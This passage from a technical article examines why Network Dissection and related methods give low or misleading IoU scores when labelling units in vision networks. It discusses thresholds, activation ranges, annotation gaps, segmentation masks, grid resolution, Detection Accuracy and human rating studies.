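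Human ratings suggest that such accidents were not common. In one layer of the living-room GAN, people looked at the images that activated each unit most and agreed on a description for 201 of the 512 units. The method gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. The other five labels belonged to units whose top images did not represent their wider behaviour. For example, people called one unit "sofa" because its top 20 images mostly highlighted sofas, but the method labelled it "ceiling" because it fired mostly on ceilings across 1,000 images. Looking only at the top images works like a very tight threshold, and it changed the name for the same reason a tight threshold would.

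Bau and colleagues dropped this rule in their 2020 paper and used the fixed 1% threshold for both a classifier and a GAN. This made the two networks easier to compare but brought back the ceiling on the score.

### Labels for several activation ranges

Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method La Rosa and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a unit several labels instead of looking for one best threshold.

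1. Collect all of the unit's non-zero activations over the dataset.
2. Sort them into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar values together. Each group covers a range of activation levels.
3. For each range, mark the pixels whose activation falls inside it, and find the label with the highest IoU.

The labels can combine up to three concepts, as in "black OR blue OR grey". The researchers preferred k-means to ranges of equal size because a fixed boundary could split the activations for one concept between two ranges. They also tried 10 and 15 ranges, but many labels then repeated.

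Some ranges had no informative label. The researchers call a range unspecialised if its label is a generic mix of colours, sometimes with a broad concept such as "sky", that recurs across many units. When they applied the method to untrained networks, where activations are random, every range got a label of this kind.

The table gives the mean IoU for each range and the share of each network's 128 units for which the range was unspecialised. Range 1 contains the lowest activations and range 5 the highest.

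| Range | ResNet-18: mean IoU | ResNet-18: unspecialised | DenseNet-161: mean IoU | DenseNet-161: unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.26 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.26 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0% | 0.11 | 5% |

The ResNet-18 layer ends with a ReLU, so it has no negative activations and its lowest range contains the values near zero. The DenseNet-161 layer has no ReLU, so the values near zero are in the middle. In both networks, activations near zero are the least informative.

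Scores are also highest in the lower activation ranges. This can happen because the range near zero and its label both cover a large part of the images. If an unrelated unit is active on a third of the pixels and its label covers half of them, the IoU is 0.25. A score of 0.27 in range 1 can therefore be weaker evidence of a match than 0.09 in range 5, and a cutoff of 0.04 does not rule out chance overlap in the lower ranges. Comparisons of scores across thresholds have to account for this overlap.

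In ResNet-18, the higher activation ranges tended to have more specific labels. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises. The researchers also saw that lower activations often surround the object that the higher ones mark. Some of this is probably an artefact of enlarging the activation map, since interpolating between a strong peak and its low neighbours always creates a ring of intermediate values around the peak, whatever is in the image.

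Other units have unrelated labels in different activation ranges. The labels of unit 368, for example, include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% had unrelated concepts among their five labels, while the rest had related concepts in every range. They warn that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas had earlier found unrelated concepts in 31% of units, but they looked only at the highest activations.

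The rise from 31% to 85% could come from using five labels per unit instead of one, since a unit counts as polysemantic if any of its labels contains something unrelated. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing an unrelated concept, 84% of units would have at least one. The rise therefore does not show that lower activations are more mixed than high ones. The 85% figure does show that a label from the top 0.5% rarely describes everything a unit responds to.

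The lower activations also affect the network's predictions. When the researchers masked the top 0.5% of activations, 12.9% of predictions changed. Masking one of the five ranges changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of predictions, and range 1 had the smallest effect. The lower ranges presumably contain many more positions than the top 0.5%, so a single position matters more at the top. But a description based only on the top 0.5% still leaves out activations that the network uses.

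*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) supports the same view for language models. Masking only a certain range of a neuron's activations suppressed the chosen concept with less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron. This would be hard to explain if a neuron had the same meaning at every level of activation.

### Threshold choices in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on a replacement for the fixed threshold. La Rosa and Gilpin write in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025, revised May 2026) that the usual choice is either the highest activations, commonly the top 0.5%, or ranges found by clustering. Their *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps the five k-means ranges. With human annotations, the mean IoU for the 512 units of a ResNet-18 again falls, from 0.219 in the lowest range to 0.070 in the highest.

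*CE-FAM* computes the IoU at many thresholds instead of choosing one. It builds a map for each concept by combining activation maps, plots the map's IoU at each threshold as a curve, and bases the score on the area under that curve. A close match at only one threshold adds little to the area.

The average over thresholds still depends on concept size. If a flawless map is active on a share n of the pixels and the concept fills a share f, the IoU rises as n/f until n reaches f, then falls as f/n. The area under this curve is f/2 + f ln(1/f), which is 0.17 for a concept that fills 5% of the pixels and 0.05 for one that fills 1%. The raw area therefore needs rescaling before it can be used to compare concepts, which is presumably why the paper's final measure is "normalized".

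Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the threshold instead. They tested how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above wrong ones, using units whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. For each network and dataset, they picked the best threshold on 5% of the units and tested it on the rest. IoU averaged 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and correlation, which uses the unit's activations without a threshold, averaged 0.88. The researchers suggest that reducing activations to "on" and "off" loses useful information, and that even a tuned threshold is unlikely to suit every unit.

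## How missing, coarse and machine-made annotations change the score

A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a faulty concept mask. A unit's IoU is lowered by every pixel where its active region differs from the mask, including pixels where the unit is right and the annotation is wrong or missing.

### What Broden's labels cover

Broden's labels differ in form as well as in number, because Bau and colleagues took each category from different collections.

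| Category | Source | What a label covers | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | ADE20K | Whole image | 38 |
| Object | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | Outlined pixels | 491 |
| Part | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | Outlined pixels | 854 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | Outlined pixels | 1,703 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | Whole image | 140 |
| Colour | Software | Every pixel of that colour | 59,250 |

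Labels vary widely around these averages because the group includes every label with at least ten images. For the rarest objects, even a perfect unit can fail to reach a score of 0.04. Suppose 30,000 images have object labels, and an object fills a tenth of the picture in each of its ten images. It then covers 0.0033% of the scored pixels. For a unit with an active share of 0.5%, the score ceiling (the smaller share divided by the larger) is 0.007. An object of that size would have to appear in 60 images for the ceiling to reach 0.04. If it appeared in 491 images, the ceiling would be 0.33.

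Rare scenes have higher ceilings because a scene label fills the whole image and only images with a scene label are scored. The 468 scenes average 38 images each, so at most about 17,800 images have a scene label. A scene with only ten images therefore covers at least 0.056% of the scored pixels, so its ceiling is at least 0.11.

Whole-image labels are coarse. The mask for "kitchen" includes the floor, the walls and the view from the window. If stoves fill 5% of each kitchen photograph, a unit that recognises kitchens by their stoves can mark every stove pixel and nothing else and still score only 0.05. With an active share of 0.5%, a unit has to mark about 13% of the pixels in an average scene's photographs to pass. Texture labels have the same problem, because a photograph labeled "striped" counts as striped throughout, even where the background is plain.

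Colour labels cover every pixel, and the average colour appears in 94% of all images. But the highest IoU a unit can reach for an average colour is about 0.055, so 74% of its active region must be on that colour to reach the 0.04 threshold. This leaves little room for naming errors. If a unit fires only on brown but the software labels 30% of its active region "orange" or "black", its IoU is 0.038, which is below the threshold.

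Human ratings suggest that Broden works less well for colours and textures than for objects. Zhou and colleagues found that 55 of the 57 units people could interpret in the first layer of an AlexNet responded to a colour or a texture. Raters accepted Network Dissection's labels for 37% of the interpretable units in that layer, compared with 71% in the last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colour and texture labels match only a minority of the good descriptions. The low maximum score for colours may add to the problem, since a correct colour label can score lower than a poorly fitting label from another category.

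### When two collections use different words

Object labels and part labels each come from two collections with their own vocabularies. Bau and colleagues merged labels that share a synonym, but ignored 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also removed words for position, so "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part became "cat" and "leg".

The merged "leg" label no longer separates cats' legs from other legs. If cat legs make up a tenth of all leg pixels, a unit that marks every cat leg and nothing else scores 0.10 on "leg".

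Merging also can't help if only one collection labels a concept. The 2017 paper does not discuss this case, but its same-category restriction implies that images from the other collections can still be included in the score. Suppose ADE20K has a label for chandeliers and Pascal-Context does not. The Pascal-Context images are still included because they have other object labels, and every chandelier in them counts as background. A unit that fires on those chandeliers loses precision, just as it does when annotators have a label for an object but overlook it.

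If a third of all chandelier pixels are in Pascal-Context images, a unit that marks every chandelier perfectly scores 0.67. A researcher could check for this without running the network again, because the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released stores the overlap counts for each image. If the unit scores much higher on one collection's images than on the other's, a difference in vocabulary may be the reason.

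### Losing half the labels

Suppose that annotators overlook half of a concept's instances at random. The unit's active region stays the same, but half of its correct pixels now count as errors, so its measured precision is halved. Its recall doesn't change, because it covers the same fraction of the remaining mask as it did of the full one. If a fraction k of the labels remains, the formula IoU = 1 / (1/p + 1/r − 1) becomes

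IoU = 1 / (1/(kp) + 1/r − 1).

Oikarinen and colleagues use this kind of deletion to compare metrics, in what they call the Missing Labels Test.

The table shows the best possible unit with an active share of 0.5%. Its precision is 100% in every row except the first, where the concept is smaller than the active region, so precision can't exceed 20%.

| Concept share f | IoU with all labels | IoU with half the labels | Drop |
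|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.091 | 9% |

Missing labels lower the score most for rare concepts, because the union shrinks less to offset the lost overlap. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels and the unit's active region covers a tenth of it, deleting half the labels halves the overlap, from 0.5% to 0.25% of the pixels. It also shrinks the union from 5% to 2.75%, so the score falls only from 0.10 to about 0.09. If the concept fills 0.5% of the pixels and the active region matches it exactly, the same deletion halves the overlap but leaves the union unchanged, so the score falls by half.

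Missing labels also make the cutoff harder to pass. If a concept truly fills 0.5% of the pixels, losing half the labels raises the real precision a unit needs from 7.7% to 11.5%. If the concept fills 5%, the required precision rises from 42% to 46%.

Rare concepts are also closer to Broden's ten-image minimum. If a concept appears in 18 images but annotators mark it in only nine, it drops out of the dataset. When a concept has only a few masks, one large mask can make up much of the total labeled area, so the score depends heavily on which instances the annotators overlooked.

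Annotations missing at random can't explain most low scores. La Rosa and colleagues found a mean precision of 14% and a mean recall of 15% in ResNet-18. A unit with those values would have an IoU of 0.078. If annotators had overlooked half of the concept at random, complete labels would double the precision to 28% but raise the IoU only to 0.108.

Real omissions are probably not random. Annotators are more likely to skip objects that are small, blurred or partly hidden, and a unit may miss the same ones. A unit that marks only the conspicuous half of a concept's pixels has an IoU of 0.50 against complete labels, but an IoU of 1 if the annotators labeled only that same half. Missing labels can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

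### Masks from a segmentation network

The 2020 version of Network Dissection avoids the mismatch between collections by using one segmentation network to label every image. This network, Unified Perceptual Parsing, was trained on ADE20K and recognises 335 kinds of object and 25 materials. Colour names again come from the pixel values. The vocabulary has no scenes or textures, so there are no whole-image labels.

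Of the 1,452 parts, 1,340 were generated mechanically. Bau and colleagues created them by taking the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around each object. A unit labeled "top half of an airplane" has therefore matched a region that no annotator outlined.

The segmentation network is also often wrong, especially about objects, where its mean IoU with human annotations is only 0.234. If its masks for an object were of average accuracy, a unit whose active region matched the object's true outline exactly would score 0.234 against them. The masks for common objects are probably better than average.

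A low score against poor masks is weak evidence of how well the unit matches the real object. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels. The segmentation network marks 234 of them and the unit marks 866. Neither marks any pixels outside the object, and they share only 100 pixels. Together they cover all 1,000 pixels, so the unit's measured IoU is 0.10, although its IoU with the object is 0.87.

This is the most extreme case possible. Like a distance, 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, so the unit's IoU with the truth can't exceed 1 − (0.234 − 0.10), or about 0.87. This case is also unlikely, because the unit and the network would have to miss almost entirely different pixels. If they missed pixels independently, the unit's IoU with the object would be about 0.15. Better masks narrow the range. If the masks had an IoU of 0.90 with the truth, a unit that scored 0.10 against them could have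 a true IoU of at most 0.20.

Errors that the unit and the segmentation network share raise the score. Both are trained on photographs, where boats are usually on water. If both mark each boat and the same patch of water around it, equal in area to the boat, the unit scores 1, although its IoU with the actual boats is 0.50.

The danger is greatest when the two networks have similar designs or training images. A test that uses no masks, such as the ImageNet test of the airplane unit, is one safeguard, but it can't show whether the unit outlines airplanes accurately.

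### Open-vocabulary masks

The 2020 network can find only the concepts in its training data. Open-vocabulary segmentation models accept a list of words from the user and mark the matching regions, even for words missing from their training labels. In their 2025 paper on open-vocabulary explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin used such a model, CAT-Seg, to label units.

They compared its masks with human annotations on the ADE20K validation images, using all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. A third set of masks came from Mask2Former, a model limited to the categories of its training dataset, COCO. The scores are for combined labels in five activation ranges, so they cannot be compared with those of the original method.

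| Source of masks | Mean IoU, lowest range | Mean IoU, highest range | Precision, highest range | Recall, highest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.219 | 0.070 | 18% | 14% |
| Mask2Former (closed) | 0.215 | 0.065 | 21% | 11% |
| CAT-Seg (open) | 0.212 | 0.079 | 21% | 14% |

The scores hardly depend on who or what made the masks. The largest gain over human annotations, 0.009 in the highest range, is small compared with the standard deviation between units, 0.044, but with 512 units it is probably not due to chance. The open-vocabulary masks raised precision and left recall almost unchanged, as expected from the formula if they fill in labels that annotators missed. But the same pattern could appear if the unit's activations and CAT-Seg's masks both extend past the edges of objects.

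The labels changed much more than the scores. From the lowest activation range to the highest, the labels from human masks and open-vocabulary masks shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts. The overlap was smallest in the highest range, which matters most for Network Dissection. One unit got the label "cdplayer" from the human masks and "videoplayer" from the CAT-Seg masks.

La Rosa and Gilpin attributed mismatches in 12% of all concepts to differences in granularity, such as "mountain" and "hill". Another 17% were mismatched with concepts that often appeared in the same images, and 19% with concepts that rarely or never did. In this last group, the unit often seemed to respond to a visual pattern that the vocabulary had no word for.

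In a study, 100 participants gave labels from human masks and labels from open-vocabulary masks the same average rating, 3.53 out of 5, for how many of the label's concepts appeared in the active regions. So for many units, several labels fit about equally well, and small differences between masks decide which one scores highest. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* accepts masks from annotators or from a model as input. The comparison supports using either source for average scores, but a label for a single unit should come with a note of which masks produced it.

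Using more detailed labels changed the scores more than changing the annotator did. The researchers repeated the comparison on 50 units with a version of ADE20K that has 847 classes. In the highest range, the mean IoU was 0.098 with human masks and 0.103 with CAT-Seg. Most of the increase probably comes from the finer labels rather than from the 50 units being easier to label, because the mean with Mask2Former, whose categories stayed the same, rose only from 0.065 to 0.071. Scores in the lower ranges hardly changed, presumably because broad labels already fit those ranges as well as finer ones.

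The choice of segmentation model also affects the score. In the highest range, five open-vocabulary models produced mean scores between 0.064 and 0.082. OpenSeed scored lowest. It has the same backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) and training dataset as the closed-vocabulary model, and their scores were almost identical. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that the two models recognise the same regions. In the lowest range, MasQCLIP averaged 0.112, about half the score of the others, because it includes "background" as a concept by default.

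Open-vocabulary masks are most useful when no suitable annotations exist. La Rosa and Gilpin also studied a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species, but had no human masks of the relevant concepts. When they used ADE20K images and annotations instead, the best matches in the highest range included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. This score is about as high as the best published for Network Dissection, but the label doesn't help explain how the network tells birds apart.

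The closed-vocabulary model could label the bird photographs only with general concepts such as "bird" or "animal". In the highest range, its labels had a mean precision of 67%, a recall of 3% and an IoU of 0.029. Dividing precision by recall shows that the masks were roughly 20 times as large as the active regions, so the IoU could not exceed about 0.05. CAT-Seg, with a list of bird species, colours, shapes and body parts, reached an IoU of 0.077.

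Participants rated the closed-vocabulary labels higher than CAT-Seg's for how many of their concepts appeared in the active regions (3.83 against 3.32), even though the closed-vocabulary labels had less than half the IoU. They rated CAT-Seg's labels higher for relevance to the task (4.30 against 2.59). "Bird" correctly describes a unit that responds to only part of a bird, but the label scores low because the mask covers the whole bird.

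## When the unit detects only part of the concept

The closed-vocabulary labels for the bird network had a mean recall of 3%. A unit may have such low recall because it marks only a small patch, such as the beak, on every bird, or because it covers whole birds in a few photographs and stays inactive in the rest. IoU can be the same in both cases, but a unit that marks every beak is a much better indicator of whether a bird is present.

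### The coarse grid

Each block of VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid covers 0.5% of the image, and many objects are smaller than that. Suppose a distant bird fills 10 by 10 pixels, is centred on a grid point and activates only that position. If the peak is twice the activation threshold, the interpolated active region covers 157 pixels, so the IoU in that image is at most 100/157, or 0.64. If the peak is three times the threshold, the region covers 308 pixels and the IoU is at most 0.32, so the stronger response gets the lower score.

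This affects larger objects less, but the active region still has to be in the right place. Interpolation lets the region's edge fall between grid points, but the edge's exact position depends on how strongly the unit fires at neighbouring points, not on the object's outline. The table shows the scores when a unit marks a square of the right size but shifted 8 pixels (half a block) right and 8 pixels down.

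| Side of the square object | Share of the image | Precision and recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 25% | 0.14 |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 77% | 0.62 |
| 128 pixels | 33% | 88% | 0.78 |

Shifts like this are likely because Zhou and colleagues anchor each activation value at the centre of the unit's receptive field. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, this field is 196 by 196 pixels, so whatever activates a unit can be far from the centre.

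*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a pixel's influence on a unit falls off roughly like a bell curve from the centre of the receptive field, so the area that matters is only a fraction of the theoretical field. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) also reports measured fields much smaller than the theoretical ones, especially in later layers. But even a field a few blocks wide allows a shift of half a block.

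In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) measured how much position and size matter. They used an AlexNet trained to detect objects and tested its units on 105 kinds of object part, such as a cat's ear. They treated each peak in a unit's activation map as a guess at the part's location, and counted the guess as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the annotated box. They scored the results by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding many instances with few false alarms.

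The best single unit for each part averaged 6.1 in the last convolutional layer when the whole receptive field was the box. The researchers then trained a regression model for each unit and part to shift and resize the boxes, and the average rose to 19.0. The units had often responded to the right part, but the box didn't fit it. Much of the gain probably came from resizing, because a receptive field in this layer covers most of the object. Network Dissection's active regions are smaller, so correcting them would probably help less.

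Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found signs that a coarse grid lowers scores. On Broden, a late GoogLeNet layer with a 7 by 7 grid matched concept masks less well than VGG-16's last convolutional layer, while an earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 by 14 grid matched them better. Different layers also learn different things, so the grid may not explain the whole difference.

### Units that fire on a distinctive part

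A unit that responds only to heads covers just part of each "dog" mask, and a finer grid would not change that. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that the parts with good detectors were mostly large, like a torso, or distinctive, like a wheel. A single unit reached an average precision of 58.2 for people's heads, and another reached 57.1 for bicycle wheels. Detectors for eyes, tails and headlights did poorly. Fong and Vedaldi show an AlexNet unit that seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Such a unit misses the legs and head in every "horse" mask.

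Suppose a dog covers 6,400 pixels, of which its head is a square of 32 by 32, or 1,024. A unit responds to the head, and its active region is the same size but 8 pixels off in both directions. Of the 1,024 active pixels, 576 are on the head, 192 on the neck and 256 on the background. For the concept "dog", this gives:

- precision of 768/1,024, or 75%
- recall of 768/6,400, or 12%
- IoU of 768/6,656, or 0.12.

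If the region matched the head exactly, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would rise only to 16% and IoU to 0.16. The shift mainly lowers precision, while the head's small size limits recall.

On this dog, the unit's IoU is higher for "head" (0.39) than for "dog". But Broden's "head" label, like its "leg" label, covers people and all animals. If dog heads make up a tenth of all head pixels, the unit's IoU for "head" drops to 0.05 across the dataset, and "dog" becomes the better match.

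### The airplane unit

VGG-16's airplane unit outlines airplanes poorly in scene photographs, with an IoU of 0.09, but its peak activation distinguishes airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Bau and colleagues classified an image as an airplane if the unit's activation exceeded 23.4 anywhere in it.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of airplane images above the threshold, and specificity, the share of other images below it. It doesn't measure how much of the airplane a unit marks, so a unit that marked only tail fins could score 100%. ImageNet photographs also differ from scene photographs in focusing on one main object, so their airplanes are probably larger and clearer.

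This measure doesn't account for how rare airplanes are. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so about 2 images in 1,000 show one. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 85.6%. Among 100,000 images, 171 of the 200 airplane images would exceed the threshold, but so would 14,371 of the 99,800 other images. Airplanes would make up only 1.2% of the images above the threshold, although that is six times their share of all images.

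Very different pairs of rates can also give the same balanced accuracy. With a sensitivity of 72.2% and a specificity of 99%, 12.6% of the alarms would be airplanes, but only 0.7% would be if the two rates were swapped.

Balanced accuracy is also poor at detecting labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version "inverse balanced accuracy", and it failed their Missing Labels Test. In the example with both rates at 85.6%, deleting half the airplane labels lowers the score only to 85.56%, because the 100 airplanes that lose their labels are counted with almost 100,000 other images.

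### Windows without the window unit

Network Dissection associates unit 314 of a GAN that generates pictures of kitchens with parts of windows. Bau and colleagues took 800 generated images with windows covering more than 5% of the picture and 800 without such large windows. A threshold on the unit's peak activation separated the two groups with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

If the errors are evenly divided, about 174 of the 800 images with large windows fall below the threshold. In a generator, the unit acts before the image exists, so the network must have made those windows without strong activity from unit 314. Bau and colleagues show two images in which windows appear even though the unit does not activate, and suggest that other units can produce windows too.

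### Detection Accuracy

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, proposed a score that counts images instead of pixels:

Detection Accuracy = images in which the active region touches the concept / images that contain the concept.

Detection Accuracy counts an instance as detected if the unit marks even one of its pixels, so the score separates poor coverage from missed instances. The two dog units from the discussion of Freiesleben both have an IoU of 0.04, but the unit that marks 40 of the 1,000 pixels on every dog has a Detection Accuracy of 100%, while the one that marks 4 dogs completely and misses the other 96 has a Detection Accuracy of 4%.

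If all instances are the same size, recall equals Detection Accuracy multiplied by the average share of the concept that the unit covers in images where the two overlap. La Rosa and colleagues (2023) measured both scores for a ResNet-18, but they call the image-based score "samples coverage" and use "detection accuracy" for pixel recall. With Network Dissection's labels, the average unit overlapped its concept in 58% of the images containing it and had a pixel recall of 15%. Dividing 15% by 58% suggests that the unit covered roughly 26% of the concept in the images where they overlapped.

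If the unit missed no images, recall would therefore be about 26%. If it fully covered the concept in the images where it already detects some of it, recall would be 58%. Poor coverage lowers recall more than missed images do, but it does not always mean that a unit responds to only part of an object. Most of the labels were scenes, whose masks fill the whole image, and an active region of 0.5% can't cover much of them.

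Better recall alone would not produce high scores either. At the mean precision of 14%, even a recall of 58% would give an IoU of only 0.13.

Detection Accuracy can be high even when a unit's precision is low, because it leaves out images without the concept. Suppose a unit fires at one random position in every image. Its Detection Accuracy is 100% for every scene label, since any active pixel in a kitchen photograph lies on "kitchen". For an object that fills a quarter of each image containing it, Detection Accuracy is about 25%, or slightly more because the active region can straddle the object's edge. A high value is therefore informative only when precision or a false-alarm rate is also reported.

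Makinwa and colleagues designed Detection Accuracy to compare labels of different lengths, since IoU almost always favours the longer label. They also tested whether the score is related to the network's performance. For each of 512 units in a ResNet-18, they took the images that both activated the unit and contained its labeled concept, and measured how often the network classified those images correctly. Across units, this classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with Detection Accuracy and only 0.04 with IoU.

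Correct predictions therefore seem more closely related to how consistently a unit responds to a concept than to how well it outlines the concept. But the correlation doesn't show that the units cause the correct predictions, because a very distinctive scene may be easy for both the unit and the whole network.

### The search for object detectors

False alarms are central to *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, a 2020 study by Ella Gale and four colleagues. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They analysed 233 units from the last convolutional layer and 4,977 from the next two layers, which are fully connected and have no spatial grid.

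For each unit, the researchers looked for the class and threshold with the highest informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on a different scale, so the airplane unit's 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

The best AlexNet unit scored 0.91, for monarch butterflies, so its hit rate must be at least 91% and its false-alarm rate at most 9%. But only 1,241 of the images show monarchs, and Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. They also call this share a false-alarm rate, which does not match their own definition. Their counts imply that the share is at most about 98%, because 9% of the images without monarchs is about 64,800 images.

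A higher threshold removes false alarms but misses more butterflies. Another unit had monarchs in 59 of its 60 most activating images, but those 59 were only 5% of the monarch images, and 72 monarch images did not activate the unit at all. When the threshold was high enough to exclude every false alarm, no unit had a hit rate above 8%.

Gale and colleagues tested units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labeled "bus" with an IoU of at least 0.04. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were from the three bus classes. The table shows the seven bus units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes.

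| Unit | IoU with "bus" | Bus images with activation above zero | Other images with activation above zero | Buses among the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 63.9% | 45 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 |
| 333 | 0.08 | 99.0% | 71.4% | 24 |
| 145 | 0.07 | 97.3% | 61.7% | 19 |
| 113 | 0.06 | 97.4% | 41.0% | 12 |
| 443 | 0.04 | 95.3% | 38.2% | 12 |
| 131 | 0.04 | 93.7% | 22.3% | 8 |

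The two percentage columns are the hit rate and false-alarm rate at a threshold of zero, which is so lenient that high values in both are unsurprising. The last column is more useful. Only 0.3% of the images are of buses, so even the weakest unit has about 27 times as many buses in its top 100 as chance would give. All seven units have some connection with buses, but only one has buses in more than half of its top images.

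In this network, units with a higher IoU tend to have more buses among their top images. The pattern is much weaker in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Its highest-scoring bus unit, with an IoU of 0.11, had no buses in its top 100 images, while a unit with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. Some of the apparent errors may be real buses, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one label and a bus in the background of a street scene would be counted as an error.

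Gale and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers of these networks contain no object detectors, but they admit that this depends on how strictly one defines the term. One standard they consider reasonable requires a unit to have, at some threshold, more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

Whether a unit meets this standard depends on the test images. Suppose a unit responds to 90% of butterflies and 4% of everything else. In a test with ten classes of 1,000 images each, it has 900 hits and 360 false alarms, so it passes. With 1,000 classes of the same size, it has 900 hits and 39,960 false alarms, so it fails, even though it responds to butterflies and to other images at the same rates as before.

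### When several units share a concept

One reply to Gale and colleagues is that a network doesn't need a complete detector in any single unit, because several units can detect a concept together. The seven bus units in VGG-16 are consistent with this idea, as are the windows that appear without unit 314. But neither example shows that the units perform better together than alone.

Fong and Vedaldi compared single units with combinations of units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each Broden concept, they learned a weighted sum of a layer's units and tested it against the best single unit on separate images. In the last convolutional layer, the weighted sum did at least as well as the single unit for 75.7% of concepts when outlining the concept, and for 88.1% when deciding whether an image contained it. Most exceptions were concepts with few training examples or, in the outlining task,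 very small objects.

Performance at outlining objects peaked with about 16 of the layer's 256 units. Fong and Vedaldi also found many images of dogs and trains in which the best single unit missed the object entirely (an IoU of 0), often because no position passed the activation threshold.

The outlining test used only images that contained the concept, so firing on other images did not lower the score. The classification test is stronger evidence about whether firing is specific to the concept, because half of its images did not contain it.

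Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that units can complement each other. They used a search algorithm to choose the best set of units for each part and pooled the units' detections. In the last convolutional layer, the mean average precision rose from 19.0 for the best single unit to 24.2 for the chosen sets, which averaged about 19 units. The same number of individually best units reached only 18.8, often because they responded to the same views of a part. The researchers apparently chose and scored the sets on the same images, so the gain may be overestimated.

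For people's heads and hair, however, the search chose a single unit. The chosen sets still produced many false alarms. They found more than half of the instances for 71 of the 105 parts, but average precision exceeded 30 for only 34 parts.

Pooling detections finds more instances but can't remove false alarms, whereas requiring several units to fire together can. Suppose three units each respond to 90% of butterflies and 4% of other images, and their errors are independent. All three fire on 73% of butterflies but only 0.0064% of other images. In the test with 1,000 classes, they would produce 729 hits and about 64 false alarms, compared with almost 40,000 false alarms for each unit alone. Real units make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Still, a network could recognise butterflies reliably this way even if no single unit met Gale and colleagues' standard.

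For 82% of the concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Fong and Vedaldi found a significant correlation between the units' IoU scores and their positive weights in the learned combination. A unit with a low score may therefore be one of several that together represent the concept, and its score relative to the other units' scores roughly indicates how much it contributes.

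## When the label is wrong, too broad, too narrow or one of several

A unit can also score low because Network Dissection has given it the wrong label. Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on scenes to test how often people agree with the labels.

The researchers started with descriptions from an earlier study, in which three people had looked at the image patches that activated a unit most, written a short phrase and stated how confident they were. According to Zhou and colleagues, the researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one given with the most confidence when people disagreed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then judged whether each phrase was valid. They accepted the phrase for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, and the researchers counted these units as interpretable.

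In the main test, raters saw 15 images for each interpretable unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the patches. The phrases were a mix of the human descriptions and Network Dissection's labels, shown in random order without their sources.

Raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 82% and 37% in the first. The table gives the last layer's results by category.

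| Category | Units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| All | 194 | 91% | 71% |

Textures stand out, with only 9 of 23 labels accepted. This may be because Broden has few texture images, which can make it too easy for a unit to get a texture label. For scenes, Network Dissection did better than people by only one unit.

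The test favored the human descriptions because it included only units whose human description had already passed one check. It excluded units with poor human descriptions even when their automatic labels were good. Raters also never judged the automatic labels of the other 62 units. If all of those were wrong, the share of good labels in the layer would be 54% instead of 71%.

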